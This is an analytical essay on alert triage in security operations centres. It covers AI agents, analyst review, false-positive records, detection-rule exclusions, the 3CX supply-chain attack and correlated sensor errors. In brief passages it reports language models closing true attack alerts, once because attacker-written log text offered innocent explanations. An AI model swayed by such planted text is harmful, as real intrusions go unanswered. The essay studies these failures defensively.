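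If analysts read only the emails the agent judged malicious, they found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. This figure assumes that the agent never errs and that about 12% of the emails in the queue are malicious. If 20% of the emails are malicious, and the agent finds 80% of them and is right about 80% of those it flags, the improvement was still threefold. Most of the improvement came from skipping the emails the agent had cleared.

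The effect on mistakes was more mixed.

| Agent's verdict | Truth | Analysts wrong, having seen the verdict | Control group wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 12% | 18% |
| Not malicious | Harmless | 14% | 35% |
| Malicious | Harmless | 54% | 48% |
| Not malicious | Malicious | 46% | 17% |

When the agent wrongly cleared a malicious email, analysts who had seen its verdict missed the threat nearly three times as often as the control group, but its correct clearances saved them from many false alarms. Bono concludes that showing analysts the emails the agent has cleared has little benefit, since they mostly agree with it. One could equally conclude that analysts should make their own judgement before they see the agent's. The control group caught 83% of the malicious emails that the agent had wrongly cleared, although it also wrongly judged about a third of the ordinary harmless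 emails to be malicious.

Software asks for approval only when it classifies something as an attack, so a person who approves automated responses would mostly see verdicts of "malicious". Bono found no sign that analysts simply accepted these verdicts from the agent. They spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the control group, and the difference between 54% and 48% could easily be chance. But if the purpose of review is to catch false alarms, the analysts still did poorly, because they confirmed the agent's verdict on more than half of the harmless emails it had labeled malicious.

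The trial is limited as evidence about containment. The analysts judged emails from a folder of screenshots and text files, and could not telephone the sender or search other logs. Each saw only one planted error of each kind. A queue of 25 emails is also too short to test what happens after months of correct verdicts, when an analyst might have stopped checking.

The format of an agent's explanations probably matters too. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2025) had 12 analysts and 12 graduate students judge simulated alerts with four kinds of explanation. They were right 65% of the time when they saw only the AI's confidence level and 82% when they could also open a structured explanation. With prose explanations alone, accuracy was 71%, and novices tended to trust them too readily. Rajhans, who works for Palo Alto Networks, warns that the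 sample was small, but the result is a reason not to judge an approval screen by how convincing analysts find it.

### What an analyst's approval adds

An analyst's approval can count as another signal with its own likelihood ratio. In Bono's trial, analysts agreed with a "malicious" verdict 88% of the time when it was right and 54% of the time when it was wrong. Their approval therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1.6, compared with 90 for an alert from sensor B.

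If the analyst on duty at the hospital were no better than this, the analyst's approval after alerts from sensors A and B would raise the probability of an attack on the records server from 45% to only about 57%. Waiting half an hour for the analyst would gain about 19 points on average, slightly less than the 24 points from isolating the server immediately. The earlier figure of about 70 points was for an analyst who was right nine times in ten.

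Analysts may do much better with alerts from a network they know. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* describes a field study in which 12 SOC employees judged real alarms from their own SOC and were right in 83% of cases. If they were that accurate for both true and false alarms, waiting would gain about 56 points and again be the better choice. However, the employees could seldom justify their decisions correctly. A hospital that asks for a written reason with each approval may therefore get a poor record of why the server went offline, even when the decision was right.

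Requiring a second signal before asking for approval would also make the analyst's task easier. With sensors A and B, requests would fall from about 1,000 a day to 18, and nearly half of those 18 would be about real attacks. An analyst could spend far more time on each request and would see enough real attacks to learn what they look like. Software could withhold an AI agent's verdict until the analyst had examined the evidence, at least when the decision can wait a few minutes.

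Knowledge of the particular network seems to matter more than general expertise. Ben-Asher and Gonzalez found this in a 2015 experiment with a simulated intrusion detector, and Alahmadi's interviews suggest why. One SOC investigated a flood of unusual traffic that came from a newly installed security tool. Nobody had told the analysts about the tool, and even the networking team at the next desks could not explain the traffic. Analysts at an outside monitoring company may know even less, because customers don't always share their network diagrams. The best person to ask about the hospital's records server may be its administrator, who would know whether someone had installed a new backup tool that afternoon.

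## How a record of false positives can mislead

An agent cannot ask a server's administrator about every alert, but it can look up how earlier alerts from the same sensor turned out. This record is useful, though agents can easily conclude more from it than the past alerts support. It shows roughly what share of those alerts were true, and often what harmless activity caused the rest. If a backup tool has set off the same alert on the hospital's records server every night for a year, and the administrator has confirmed the cause, it would be wasteful to investigate tonight's alert as though it were the first.

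### Two hundred false alerts

Suppose analysts have checked 200 alerts from sensor A and correctly found that every one was benign. The next alert could still be true. If a share *p* of the sensor's alerts are true, the chance of 200 benign alerts in a row is (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1.5%. Statisticians call this figure the 95% upper bound. The true share could be higher, but then a run of 200 benign alerts would happen less than one time in 20. For a run of *n* benign alerts, the general formula is

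upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

Suppose only 10 of the 200 alerts came from the rule that raised the new alert. The other 190 came from different rules in the same sensor, so they are weak evidence about the new alert. With *n* = 10, the bound is about 26%.

The clerk's laptop is worth isolating if the probability of an attack is above about 2%. An agent that relied on the record for the whole sensor would conclude that no alert from sensor A could justify isolating the laptop. The rule's own record doesn't settle the question, because ten benign alerts are too few to rule out that 26% of the rule's alerts are true. They don't show that the rate is that high, either.

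Both bounds also count each alert as separate evidence. If one nightly backup caused 190 of the 200 alerts, the analysts have mostly learned that this backup sets off false alerts.

### Alerts that nobody checked

An analyst in a busy SOC may close an alert as a false positive just to clear the queue. *WARDEN*, Zane's master's thesis on an AI agent for triage, describes operators who dismiss alerts without proper checks because they have to meet response-time targets.

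AI agents also close true alerts. In Canale's simulation, a language model closed about 90% of the false alerts, but also 21 to 31 of the 59 alerts that showed it an attack. This left 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that the sensors had detected with no alert in the analysts' queue. Counting these closures as correct would put real attacks on record as false positives.

The table shows how the bounds change if all the alerts are closed as benign but the checking was less thorough.

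| How analysts checked the alerts | Upper bound from all 200 alerts | Upper bound from the rule's 10 alerts |
|---|---|---|
| They checked every alert and made no mistakes | 1.5% | 26% |
| They checked every alert but would miss half of the true ones | 3% | 52% |
| They correctly checked a random tenth and closed the rest unread | 14% | 95% |
| They checked none | No bound | No bound |

An agent that takes every closure at face value will calculate the figures in the first row whichever row is correct.

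Wrong closures can also lead to more wrong closures. Suppose a rule raises 50 alerts, 10 of them true, and an agent wrongly closes 5 of those 10. The rule's recorded precision is then 10% instead of 20%. If the agent reads that record before judging the next 50 alerts, it may be more sceptical and close 8 of the next 10 true ones. The recorded precision over all 100 alerts would then be 7%, although the rule's true precision is still 20%.

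### Why a noisy sensor still counts

An agent can misuse even an accurate record by deciding that a noisy sensor is worthless. Sensor A's precision is only 0.9%, so about one in six runs of 200 alerts would contain no true alert, but a single alert from the sensor still multiplies the odds of an attack by 90.

The starting odds that a session is malicious, 1 to 9,999, already account for the rarity of attacks, so an agent that also discounts sensor A for its false alerts counts that rarity twice. To find how much weight to give an alert, the agent should divide the odds that the alert is true, about 1 to 111, by the starting odds, which again gives 90.

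An alert would be worthless only if the session it flagged were no more likely to be malicious than one picked at random, which here is a 1 in 10,000 chance. Analysts would have to confirm about 30,000 alerts in a row as benign to bring the upper bound on a flagged session's chance of being malicious that low.

This mistake can defeat a corroboration rule. Suppose sensors A and B both raise alerts about the hospital's records server. If their errors are independent, the probability of an attack is 45%, and isolating the server gains about 24 points on average. An agent that has dismissed sensor A counts only sensor B's alert, so a two-signal rule would never trigger. The agent estimates the probability at 0.9% and leaves the server connected. In the organisation with 10 attacks a day, it would respond to none of the 8.1 that set off both sensors.

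The opposite mistake is to trust a sensor because nobody recorded its errors. When software automatically blocks a harmless website, an employee who cannot open it may try another site, and no analyst hears about the error.

If analysts have checked 20 of a rule's alerts and found them all true, the 95% upper bound on its share of false alerts is about 14%. A lack of complaints about 20 unchecked alerts gives no such bound. The list of known mistakes is empty in both cases, so an agent that sees only the list cannot tell them apart.

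### When the past stops being a guide

The upper bound also holds only if future alerts have the same causes as past ones. A new program, a change in staff, or an attacker who takes over a trusted program can change those causes.

An attacker can also make a rule look unreliable on purpose. An intruder who controls an unimportant laptop might run a harmless command that sets off the rule every morning for a month. Analysts would investigate the first few alerts, find nothing wrong and eventually set the sensor to ignore the command. The intruder could then use the same command to do harm. Every verdict in the record might have been correct at the time, because the command had done no damage yet.

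This tactic works best if the analysts add an exclusion, a condition that stops a rule from raising an alert. Exclusions are a particularly durable record because the rule stops producing evidence about the activity it ignores.

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran measured how long exclusions last in SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules that many organisations use. They examined 8,234 revisions that changed a rule's logic. A program compared the old and new versions of each rule and counted an exclusion as added if the new version ignored more activity without gaining any new conditions for raising an alert. One of the researchers checked a sample by hand and found that about 83% of the additions the program identified were correct. They estimated that the program found about 91% of all additions.

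Maintainers added exclusions in 1,642 revisions and withdrew them in 304. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions changed, 481 ended up narrower and only 37 wider. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force three years after maintainers added them. About half of the withdrawals happened within the first six months.

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that people normally review a rule because it has raised an alert, so an exclusion removes the event that would make someone reconsider it. They did not test this explanation, but it fits the timing.

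One rule in the collection detects programs that load a Windows component for managing shadow copies, the snapshots from which users can restore old files. Backup software loads this component, and so does ransomware just before it starts encrypting. Of the 27 exclusions in the rule's history, 24 remain, and maintainers only changed the spelling of the other three. In October 2022 they excluded everything in the two standard Program Files folders and told users in a comment to replace this with the specific applications they run. That exclusion was still in the rule three and a half years later.

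The collection covers 329 of the attack techniques in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, and 84 of them depend on a single rule. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran found no link between an exclusion's survival and whether its rule was the only one for a technique, so there is no sign that maintainers take more care when no other rule could detect the same attack. Of the 71 exclusions on such rules, 63 were still in force, compared with 1,093 of the 1,268 on other rules. The smaller group had only eight withdrawals, so the study could have missed a moderate difference.

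Many of the exclusions would also be easy to exploit. An attacker without administrator rights could satisfy 64% of those based on file paths just by choosing a file's name or location. The rules are public, so an attacker can look up which names to use. The study presents no evidence that anyone has exploited a particular exclusion this way.

Even a well-kept collection would probably add more exclusions than it withdrew, because an exclusion for a backup tool, for example, should remain as long as people use the tool. The ratio of 5.4 to 1 is therefore not itself evidence of bad maintenance. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran cannot tell which exclusions are wrong, because this depends on the network where the rule runs. The maintainers of a public collection respond to reports from many organisations, so an individual SOC may behave differently. But an organisation that copies these rules inherits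 exclusions for software it may never have used, and its agents will receive no alert when an attacker exploits one of those exclusions.

### The 3CX alerts of March 2023

In March 2023, many organisations dismissed true alerts about a program they trusted. Attackers linked by security researchers to North Korea had put malicious code into the desktop application of 3CX, a telephone software maker with more than 600,000 customers. The altered program reached customers through 3CX's normal updates and carried the company's signature.

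SentinelOne (2023) reports that its EDR software began detecting suspicious behaviour by the 3CX desktop app on 22 March and quarantined the installers by default. According to Sophos, customers began discussing possible false positives the same day. Moderators on 3CX's forum appeared to blame SentinelOne and told customers to contact that company, according to TechTarget's *3CX desktop app compromised, abused in supply chain attack*.

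In an interview cited by ReversingLabs, 3CX's chief executive, Nick Galea, said the company had checked the program on VirusTotal, a website that scans files with dozens of antivirus engines. The scans gave no new warnings, so 3CX assumed that SentinelOne had made a mistake.

The number of engines that did not flag the file was only weak evidence that the alert was false. SentinelOne had detected the program's behavior, which a scan of the file may not reveal. If the malicious code was new to all the engines, they could all have missed it for that reason.

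Network sensors also had little to detect at first, because the malware waited before it contacted the attackers. Huntress (2023) found a seven-day delay, while MITRE ATT&CK's *3CX Supply Chain Attack* describes a random delay of one to four weeks. A security team that waited a few days for a second signal could easily have become more confident that the first alert was false.

Meanwhile, many organisations and the companies that managed their security told their software to allow the application, according to ReversingLabs. Fortinet, which sells a competing EDR product, also says that many organisations created exceptions, which it calls poorly scoped, but neither company counted them.

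CrowdStrike reported the attack on 29 March, and 3CX then urged customers to uninstall the application. In a later statement, 3CX said it received reports from a third party that day but didn't mention the previous week's alerts. By 29 March the malware had been able to steal passwords stored in browsers, and NCSC Ireland's *3CX Supply Chain Compromise* notes reports that the attackers had taken direct control in some cases.

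Huntress, which monitors smaller organisations, sent 2,783 incident reports about malicious versions of the program, from a pool of about 8,000 computers that ran 3CX software. Although it had strong evidence of an attack, it decided not to isolate the computers automatically because doing so might have cut off its customers' telephones.

Opponents of a two-signal rule can cite 3CX as a case where one behavioural sensor was right and a search for confirmation gave false reassurance. For records of false positives, the case shows more narrowly that two rules in the same product can differ greatly in reliability. Fortinet's "Dynamic Code" rule raised an alert when someone installed the 3CX application, even an unaltered copy, because of how 3CX had written it. Fortinet says customers can safely make an exception for this alert. Its "Unmapped Executable" rule detected the final malicious program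 when it tried to connect to the network, and Fortinet says this rule is very rarely wrong.

Suppose an agent had seen 200 Dynamic Code alerts about 3CX and correctly recorded all of them as false. If it kept one record for the whole application, that record would have seemed an excellent reason to dismiss the first Unmapped Executable alert. An exception for everything 3CX's program did would have had the same effect. Elastic Security Labs' *Elastic users protected from SUDDENICON's supply chain attack* warned users not to make exceptions for two other kinds of alert about the program, which flag code that a program has hidden or inserted into another program.

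### Agents that store past verdicts

An AI agent can consult past verdicts on every alert, so it can save a lot of work but also repeat a mistake quickly. Zane's WARDEN first compares each alert with analysts' list of known false positives. If an alert matches exactly, the software closes it immediately. If the match is unclear, a language model decides whether the entry applies. An investigating agent handles the remaining alerts, and a second agent challenges its verdict when the alert is severe or the first agent's confidence is low.

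In a trial on 60 real alerts, the first filter closed nine (15%) in an average of 0.1 seconds, compared with an average of 233 seconds for all 60. This saves a lot of time, but nine closures are too few to show that the filter is safe. Even if all nine were correct, the 95% upper bound on the share of its closures that are wrong would be about 28%. Zane also reports that analysts were satisfied with 90% of the results, but this measures their opinion of the system, not its accuracy. He lists the false-positive filter's limited awareness of context as a weakness.

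Tools that search source code for security flaws, like intrusion detection systems, raise mostly false alarms. *Memoir* (Guan, Hou and colleagues, 2026) stores the reasons that past alerts from these tools were false. A typical reason is that a program accepts file names only from a fixed list, so an attacker can't use it to open other files. When a new alert arrives, Memoir retrieves similar cases and checks that the new code has the same protection before relying on those cases.

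The best version dismissed every false alert in the test but also three of the six true ones. Guan and colleagues also compared ways of adding new cases to the memory.

| How the system updates its memory | False alerts dismissed | True alerts dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps the original memory | 79% | 3 of 6 |
| It adds new cases without checking them | 100% | 6 of 6 |
| It checks new cases before adding them | 87% | 3 of 6 |

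With unchecked updates, the system dismissed every alert in the test, yet it had a higher F1 score than the version with checked updates. F1 here combines the share of false alerts that the system dismissed with the share of its dismissals that were correct. Dismissing everything earned a high score because nearly all the alerts were false. A security operations center (SOC) that used this measure to choose an agent could pick one that dismisses every alert, including those for real attacks.

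These figures are weak evidence. Checked and unchecked updates differ by only three true alerts. The paper also calls the comparison an "illustrative scenario" and discusses what would follow "if the actual results show the same pattern", so it is unclear whether the researchers measured the results or made them up as an example.

The figures from Memoir's use at the Chinese technology company Tencent can also mislead. For one tool, false alerts fell from 149 to 8 and precision rose from 65% to 85%. If precision has its usual meaning, the share of alerts that are true, then true alerts must also have fallen, from about 277 to about 45. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that higher precision does not show that the system kept all the true alerts.

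No experiment has separately measured how a misleading record affects agents that carry out responses. WARDEN and Memoir classify alerts, and neither test compared how the same agent isolated machines when given an accurate history and when given a misleading one. The arithmetic shows how an agent could go wrong, and people made a similar mistake in the 3CX case, but how often response agents do so is unknown.

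### Using a record safely

If it ignored the history of earlier alerts, the Illinois centre would need about 65 agents working around the clock to investigate its 24,000 alerts a day, at WARDEN's average of 233 seconds per alert. Many of those alerts had legitimate causes that analysts could have identified once and then recognised again.

The most useful safeguard is to keep a separate record for each rule and, where possible, each known cause. The records of other rules in the same sensor can provide a rough first estimate for a new rule, but the agent should give them less weight as more of the new rule's own alerts are verified.

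The record should also show who checked each alert and what they found. An alert that an analyst closed unread should not count as a verified false positive, nor should one about an authorised security test. A SOC that cannot check every alert can check a random sample of closures, including those made by agents. For a rule with no true alerts so far, about 149 verified benign alerts would bring the upper bound below the laptop's 2% threshold. If the rule raises ten alerts a month, collecting that many will take 15 months even if analysts check every one.

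Dhananjeyan and Kumaran recommend an expiry or review date for every exclusion, so that someone has to decide whether to keep it. Maintainers could begin with the 12% of file-path exclusions that are both broad and open to any program, and leave alone the 18% that name a specific file in a protected folder. Software could also warn maintainers before they narrow the only rule for a technique.

Expiry dates discard evidence. If verdicts expire after six months, a rule with ten alerts a month never has more than 60 in its record, and the upper bound stays near 5%. A software update is probably a better reason to review an exclusion than a fixed date alone. Someone who had allowed one version of 3CX's application would then have had to decide again when the altered version arrived. Such a review would not have helped those who first made an exception after installing the altered version.

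An agent should also never dismiss an alert on history alone. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) describes a triage system with a similar rule. The language model that makes the final decision may call an alert false only if the evidence explains the activity as harmless or the alert itself contains no sign of an attack. According to the model's instructions, a false-positive verdict may mean no person ever reviews the alert. The model must also judge the specific activity, so other events on the same machine are not enough to decide the verdict.

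A year of harmless backups on the hospital's server would explain tonight's alert only if the same program were copying the same kind of files to the usual place. If the program were new or the destination had changed, the agent would have to investigate, no matter how many earlier alerts had been false.

Even after an agent dismisses an alert, the SOC can keep it as a weak signal. Software can remove the alert from the analysts' queue without deleting it, then retrieve it if sensor B raises an alert about the same server ten minutes later. An exclusion inside the detection rule prevents this because the rule never generates the first alert.

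## When two signals are independent, and what combining them gains

Sensor B's alert adds less evidence to sensor A's when the two sensors tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors are independent and both raise alerts about the hospital's records server, the probability of an attack is 45%, slightly above the 40% that justifies isolating the server. Even a small amount of shared error brings the probability below 40%, which makes isolation the wrong choice.

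### Independence among harmless sessions

Two events are independent if learning that one has happened does not change the probability of the other. Alerts from two good sensors cannot be independent over all sessions, because attacks tend to set off both, which is the reason for using two sensors. In the organisation with 10 malicious sessions among 100,000, A and B each flag 1,009 sessions a day. About 18 sessions set off both, compared with about 10 if A and B flagged sessions at random, because the overlap includes 8.1 attacks.

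Dependence between signals A and B is harmful when an alert from A on a benign session makes an alert from B more likely. If B flags 1% of all benign sessions and also 1% of the benign sessions that A has flagged, then A's alerts don't make B's more likely, and statisticians call the false alarms conditionally independent.

After A has raised an alert, the weight of B's alert is

likelihood ratio = P(B alerts | attack, A alerted) / P(B alerts | benign, A alerted).

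With independent errors, this ratio is 90% divided by 1%, or 90. Dependence among attacks can raise it only to 100, because the numerator cannot exceed 100%, but dependence among benign sessions can lower it to 0.9 by raising the denominator from 1% to 100%.

### Common causes of false alarms

Two sensors can raise a false alarm together because they share data, software or knowledge, or because one event outside them affects both.

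| What the sensors share | How one mistake becomes two alerts |
|---|---|
| A log | An EDR rule and a SIEM rule match the same record of a program starting |
| A rule set | Two products use the same public rule, including its faults |
| A threat feed | Two products look up a file in one list, which wrongly rates it as bad |
| A vendor | A faulty update reaches the company's endpoint and email products on the same day |
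| An alert | EDR software forwards its alert to the SIEM, which raises another under its own name |
| A legitimate job | A backup signs in to every server, reads thousands of files and sends them across the network |
| An attacker's text | Misleading words in a command appear in the log, the alert and the case notes |

A forwarded alert depends entirely on the original, so it adds no evidence, but an analyst who sees two product names may count two signals. Dependence is harder to notice when two products share a feed. In the SentinelOne case, a rival product that used the same faulty feed could have repeated the mistake and appeared to confirm it.

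The legitimate job is the hardest cause of shared false alerts to remove, because the sensors it triggers may have no data, software or vendor in common. Suppose the hospital moves its records to new storage at 2 am. The network sensor flags the large transfer, the sign-in system flags an administrator's account on 40 machines, and the endpoint sensor flags a program that reads thousands of files. Each observation is accurate, but there is no attack. A fourth kind of sensor might well raise an alert too, which would make the false case for an attack look stronger. Telling a migration from a theft requires evidence that differs between the two, such as where the files went or whether anybody had scheduled the work.

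Text that an attacker controls can mislead several reviewers at once. In Canale's simulation, a language model sometimes closed an alert because the attack's own log fields contained plausible innocent explanations. A second model that read the same fields would therefore not be an independent reviewer.

Shared causes can also make sensors miss the same intrusion. An intruder with a stolen password may look like an ordinary employee to every sensor, and two SIEMs that copied the same public rules will have copied the same exclusions.

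### What a small overlap costs

Suppose B still flags 1% of benign sessions overall, but 10% of those A has flagged. B then confirms 100 of A's 1,000 daily false alarms instead of 10. If the sensors detect the same attacks as before, precision falls from 45% to about 7.5%.

| Share of A's false alarms that B confirms | Benign sessions that set off both per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 10 | 45% |
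| 2% | 20 | 29% |
| 5% | 50 | 14% |
| 10% | 100 | 7.5% |
| 50% | 500 | 1.6% |
| 100% | 1,000 | 0.8% |

In the last row, requiring B's agreement is slightly worse than acting on A alone, because B removes no false alarms and misses one attack in ten.

A probability of 7.5% is still above the 2% threshold for the clerk's laptop, but far below the server's 40%. Isolating the server would lose about 163 points on average, instead of gaining 24. Isolating it is worthwhile only if the signals are almost independent, with B confirming no more than about 1.2% of A's false alarms. For the laptop, the limit is about 40%. People propose a two-signal rule mainly for high-risk responses, where independence matters most.

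To detect the problem, an organisation has to count how many of A's false alarms B confirmed. B's overall false-alarm rate would not reveal it, because that rate is 1% in every row of the table. Even the correlation between A's and B's false alarms is only about 0.09 in the 10% row, on a scale where 1 means that they always coincide.

A better third signal can make up for much of this loss. If sensor C's errors are unrelated to those of A and B, an alert from C would raise the probability from 7.5% to 88%.

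### Twenty-seven programs with related faults

Buying sensors from different vendors removes some common causes of error, but separate development does not guarantee independent errors. The best-known evidence comes from N-version programming, in which programmers working separately each write a program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. Its advocates hoped that different people would make different mistakes.

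In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested this with 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine. Each student wrote a program that decided from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor, and was told not to discuss the project with the others. Every program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already undergone several million tests.

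Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, when only about 126 such cases would be expected if failures were independent. On two of the cases, eight programs failed at once.

A second program was still useful. Calculations from the published counts show that one program failed on an average of 702 of the million cases, while both members of a randomly chosen pair failed on an average of 13. If failures had been independent, both would have failed on about 0.4. Requiring two programs to agree therefore cut undetected failures by a factor of at least 54, compared with almost 2,000 under independence.

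About half of the faults affected two or more programs. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by testing whether the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot one of these cases. This fault made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Distance between the programmers did not help much either. One Virginia program and one Irvine program failed together 325 times, when only about two joint failures would be expected if their failures were independent.

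Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people get the same parts wrong. This probably applies to intrusion detection too, since some administrative work looks like an attack no matter which company made the sensor.

The experiment covered one problem and programs of at most about 1,000 lines, and most of the students had little professional experience. The researchers warned that the result might not extend to other software. The experiment was also controversial, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accuse some proponents of N-version programming of making inaccurate statements about their work. Still, one clear counterexample is enough to show that it isn't safe to assume programs fail independently just because different people wrote them.

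High costs long confined N-version programming mostly to safety-critical systems. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), language models have made programs so cheap that people are again experimenting with writing many versions of a program from one specification. A SOC could ask a model to write a second detection rule for each attack, but if the same model wrote both rules from the same description, they could easily miss the same cases.

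### Choosing a second sensor that fails differently

Littlewood and Strigini argue in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (2004) that claims of independent failure are rarely, if ever, correct. Even two systems with nothing in common except their inputs can have related failures, because some inputs are difficult for both. But they also point out that, ideally, two systems would never fail on the same input, which would be better than independence.

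They distinguish three ways to reduce shared failures. Separation removes common influences, for instance by keeping development teams apart. Forced diversity requires the systems to work differently, for instance by having two programs use different algorithms. In tailored diversity, designers who know when one system is likely to fail choose a second that works well in those conditions. Their hardware example is a pair of components that are most reliable at different temperatures.

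For a SOC, separation could mean buying from two vendors that collect their own data. Forced diversity could mean pairing an endpoint sensor with one that monitors sign-ins. Tailored diversity would mean using the SOC's records to choose the second sensor. If backups and software updates cause most of A's false alarms, the best sensor to pair with A is one that doesn't raise alerts during backups and updates. Suppose such a sensor also flags only 0.1% of A's false alarms and still detects 90% of the attacks. One benign session a day would then set off both sensors, and precision would be 89%, about twice what it would be if the sensors' errors were independent.

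Littlewood and Strigini argue that probability is the right way to express a defender's uncertainty about a deliberate attack, even if the attacker knows what will happen next. They are responding to some security specialists, who object that probabilities do not apply to deliberate attacks. They concede that the estimates may be little more than educated guesses. The calculations are still useful if one design performs better than another over a wide range of guesses, as a tailored second sensor does here.

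Two identical sensors protect against an accidental failure such as a broken cable, but an intruder who can evade one can usually evade both. Different products can also fail together. In the 3CX case, a scan with dozens of antivirus engines gave no new warning about a program that contained malicious code. Error rates for each product do not show how often two products are wrong about the same file, so a buyer should not multiply those rates as if the errors were independent.

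### Either sensor or both

An organisation can also respond when either sensor raises an alert. The choice determines which kind of dependence is dangerous.

| How the errors are related | Either sensor: attacks caught / benign sessions hit per day | Both sensors: attacks caught / benign sessions hit per day |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 9.9 / 1,990 | 8.1 / 10 |
| B confirms 10% of A's false alarms | 9.9 / 1,900 | 8.1 / 100 |
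| B misses half of the attacks that A misses | 9.5 / 1,990 | 8.5 / 10 |

Shared false alarms slightly help a policy that responds when either sensor alerts, because they reduce the number of different sessions it wrongly responds to. But if a policy requires both sensors to alert, shared false alarms multiply its mistakes by ten. Shared misses reduce the number of attacks that the first policy catches and increase the number that the second catches.

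If an alert from either sensor is enough to trigger the response, precision is about 0.5%, so the policy suits only very minor actions, such as saving extra logs. The SOC could use the same two sensors to start collecting evidence when either one raises an alert and to isolate a server only when both do. It would then want the sensors to miss different attacks and to raise false alarms about different activity.

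### Risk-based alerting

Many SOCs already combine signals through risk-based alerting, which users of the Splunk SIEM have promoted since 2018. Each alert adds to a risk score for a machine or user, and the system notifies an analyst only when the total is high enough or when, for example, three different rules have matched within a day. SOCs have reported large benefits at Splunk's conferences, though without controlled comparisons. One reported that the share of its alerts that were true rose from 7% to 33%, and another that its alerts fell 800-fold.

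Uetz and colleagues published the first systematic evaluation of the method in September 2026. They adapted it to rank alerts, so that analysts could start with the highest score and work down until they ran out of time. Five modules each gave every alert a score between 0 and 1.

| Module | What raises an alert's score | Best window | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety | More different rules matched on the same machine | One hour | 0.87 |
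| Accumulation | More alerts of any kind on the same machine | One minute | 0.81 |
| Severity | The rule's author gave it a higher severity level | None | 0.72 |
| Aperiodicity | This type of alert does not recur at regular intervals | One day | 0.57 |
| Rarity | This type of alert is uncommon | One day | 0.48 |
| All five, weighted | A high weighted average of the five scores | As above | 0.92 |

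AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of true alerts scoring above a cut-off against the share of false alerts scoring above it, for every cut-off. AUROC equals the chance that a randomly chosen true alert scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and a random ranking has 0.5.

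A high AUROC does not imply high precision, because AUROC does not depend on how many false alerts there are. With 1,000 false alerts and an AUROC of 0.92, a true alert would have 80 false ones ranked above it on average. That is much better for an analyst than the 500 expected in a random order, but automatically isolating the machine behind every alert ranked that high could isolate 80 machines because of false alerts.

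The eight datasets came from four test networks and one company's production servers, where Uetz and colleagues simulated an attack during normal business. The share of true alerts ranged from 0.5% to 98% across the datasets. To avoid tuning the combined score to its test data, the researchers chose the weights for each dataset using the other seven. Variety had the largest average weight, 44%.

A plausible reason variety did better than accumulation is that a badly configured program may set off one rule thousands of times, whereas an intruder who breaks in, collects passwords and copies files is likely to set off several rules. Accumulation also failed badly in one dataset, where counting all the alerts within an hour ranked nearly every false alert above every true one. The averages of 0.87 and 0.81 come from only eight datasets with widely varying results, so the size of variety's advantage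 is uncertain.

The comparison also provides no evidence about independent sensors, because variety counted different rules and each dataset contained alerts from only one security system. Two rules in one product may read the same log, so high variety can have one common cause. Practitioners use a version that looks for alerts from several types of source, but this experiment could not test it.

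The rarity result seems inconsistent with the finding from the Illinois computing centre, where the affected machines had unusually rare sets of alerts on the days of successful attacks. One possible explanation is that a single attack can set off the same rule thousands of times, which makes its alerts common in the data even though attacks are rare. In one test network, web-server errors caused by the attack made up 31% of all alerts. Leaving out both rarity and aperiodicity raised the combined AUROC slightly, to 0.93.

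The combined ranking could save analysts a lot of work. In one dataset, 44 of 9,186 alerts were true, and the top tenth of the ranking contained 43 of them. A ranking by severity would have put about 29 there. Even so, fewer than 5% of the alerts in that top tenth were true. Responding automatically to all of them could make sense for a laptop but not for the records server.

The figure of 0.92 is also a problem for automated response because the software scored each alert using alerts from both before and after it. For variety, this meant waiting half an hour, and CrowdStrike's average criminal intruder reaches another machine in about that time. When the software used only earlier alerts, the combined AUROC fell to 0.75, barely above the 0.72 for severity alone. Uetz and colleagues call this drop manageable for SOCs that need a ranking in real time. For containment, it removes most of the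 benefit of combining signals, because the corroborating alerts often come after the one the software has to judge.

### Corroboration in a simulated company

Canale tested corroboration across many kinds of log in a simulated company of 200 people, modelled on Google's publicly described infrastructure. The company's 35 log sources record about 415,000 events a day. The simulation includes 26 types of attack and harmless activity that resembles them, such as nightly backups and emergency repairs. The main measure is the share of attacks the software finds while raising at most ten false positives a day.

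The software keeps a risk *r* between 0 and 1 for each person, device and service. A signal with weight *w* raises it to

new risk = 1 − (1 − *r*) × (1 − *w*).

Two signals, each with a weight of 0.5, therefore raise the risk from 0 to 0.75. This would be the probability that at least one of two independent signals was right, so the formula assumes independence.

In the version that Canale recommends, the weight depends on how often the rule behind the signal matches:

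*w* = *s* / (1 + *f*/10),

where *s* is the signal's own score and *f* is the number of times a day that its rule fires. A score of 0.8 gives a weight of 0.67 if the rule fires twice a day, but less than 0.01 if it fires 1,000 times. Accumulated risk halves every six hours.

The software raises an alert when the risk reaches 0.7 and either two different signals support it or one signal has a weight of at least 0.5. This is a compromise between the two sides of the argument, because a second signal is needed only when no single signal is strong. Normally, two different rules count as two signals, but in one variant the signals had to come from different detectors, such as a set of fixed rules and a model of each user's normal behaviour.

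| How the software combined signals | False positives per day | Attacks found | Attacks found within ten false positives a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| It added the scores | 399 | 61% | 2% |
| Two different rules, mild discount for frequent ones | 290 | 62% | 10% |
| Two different detectors | 78 | 58% | 18% |
| Two different rules, strong discount for frequent ones | 30 | 62% | 49% |

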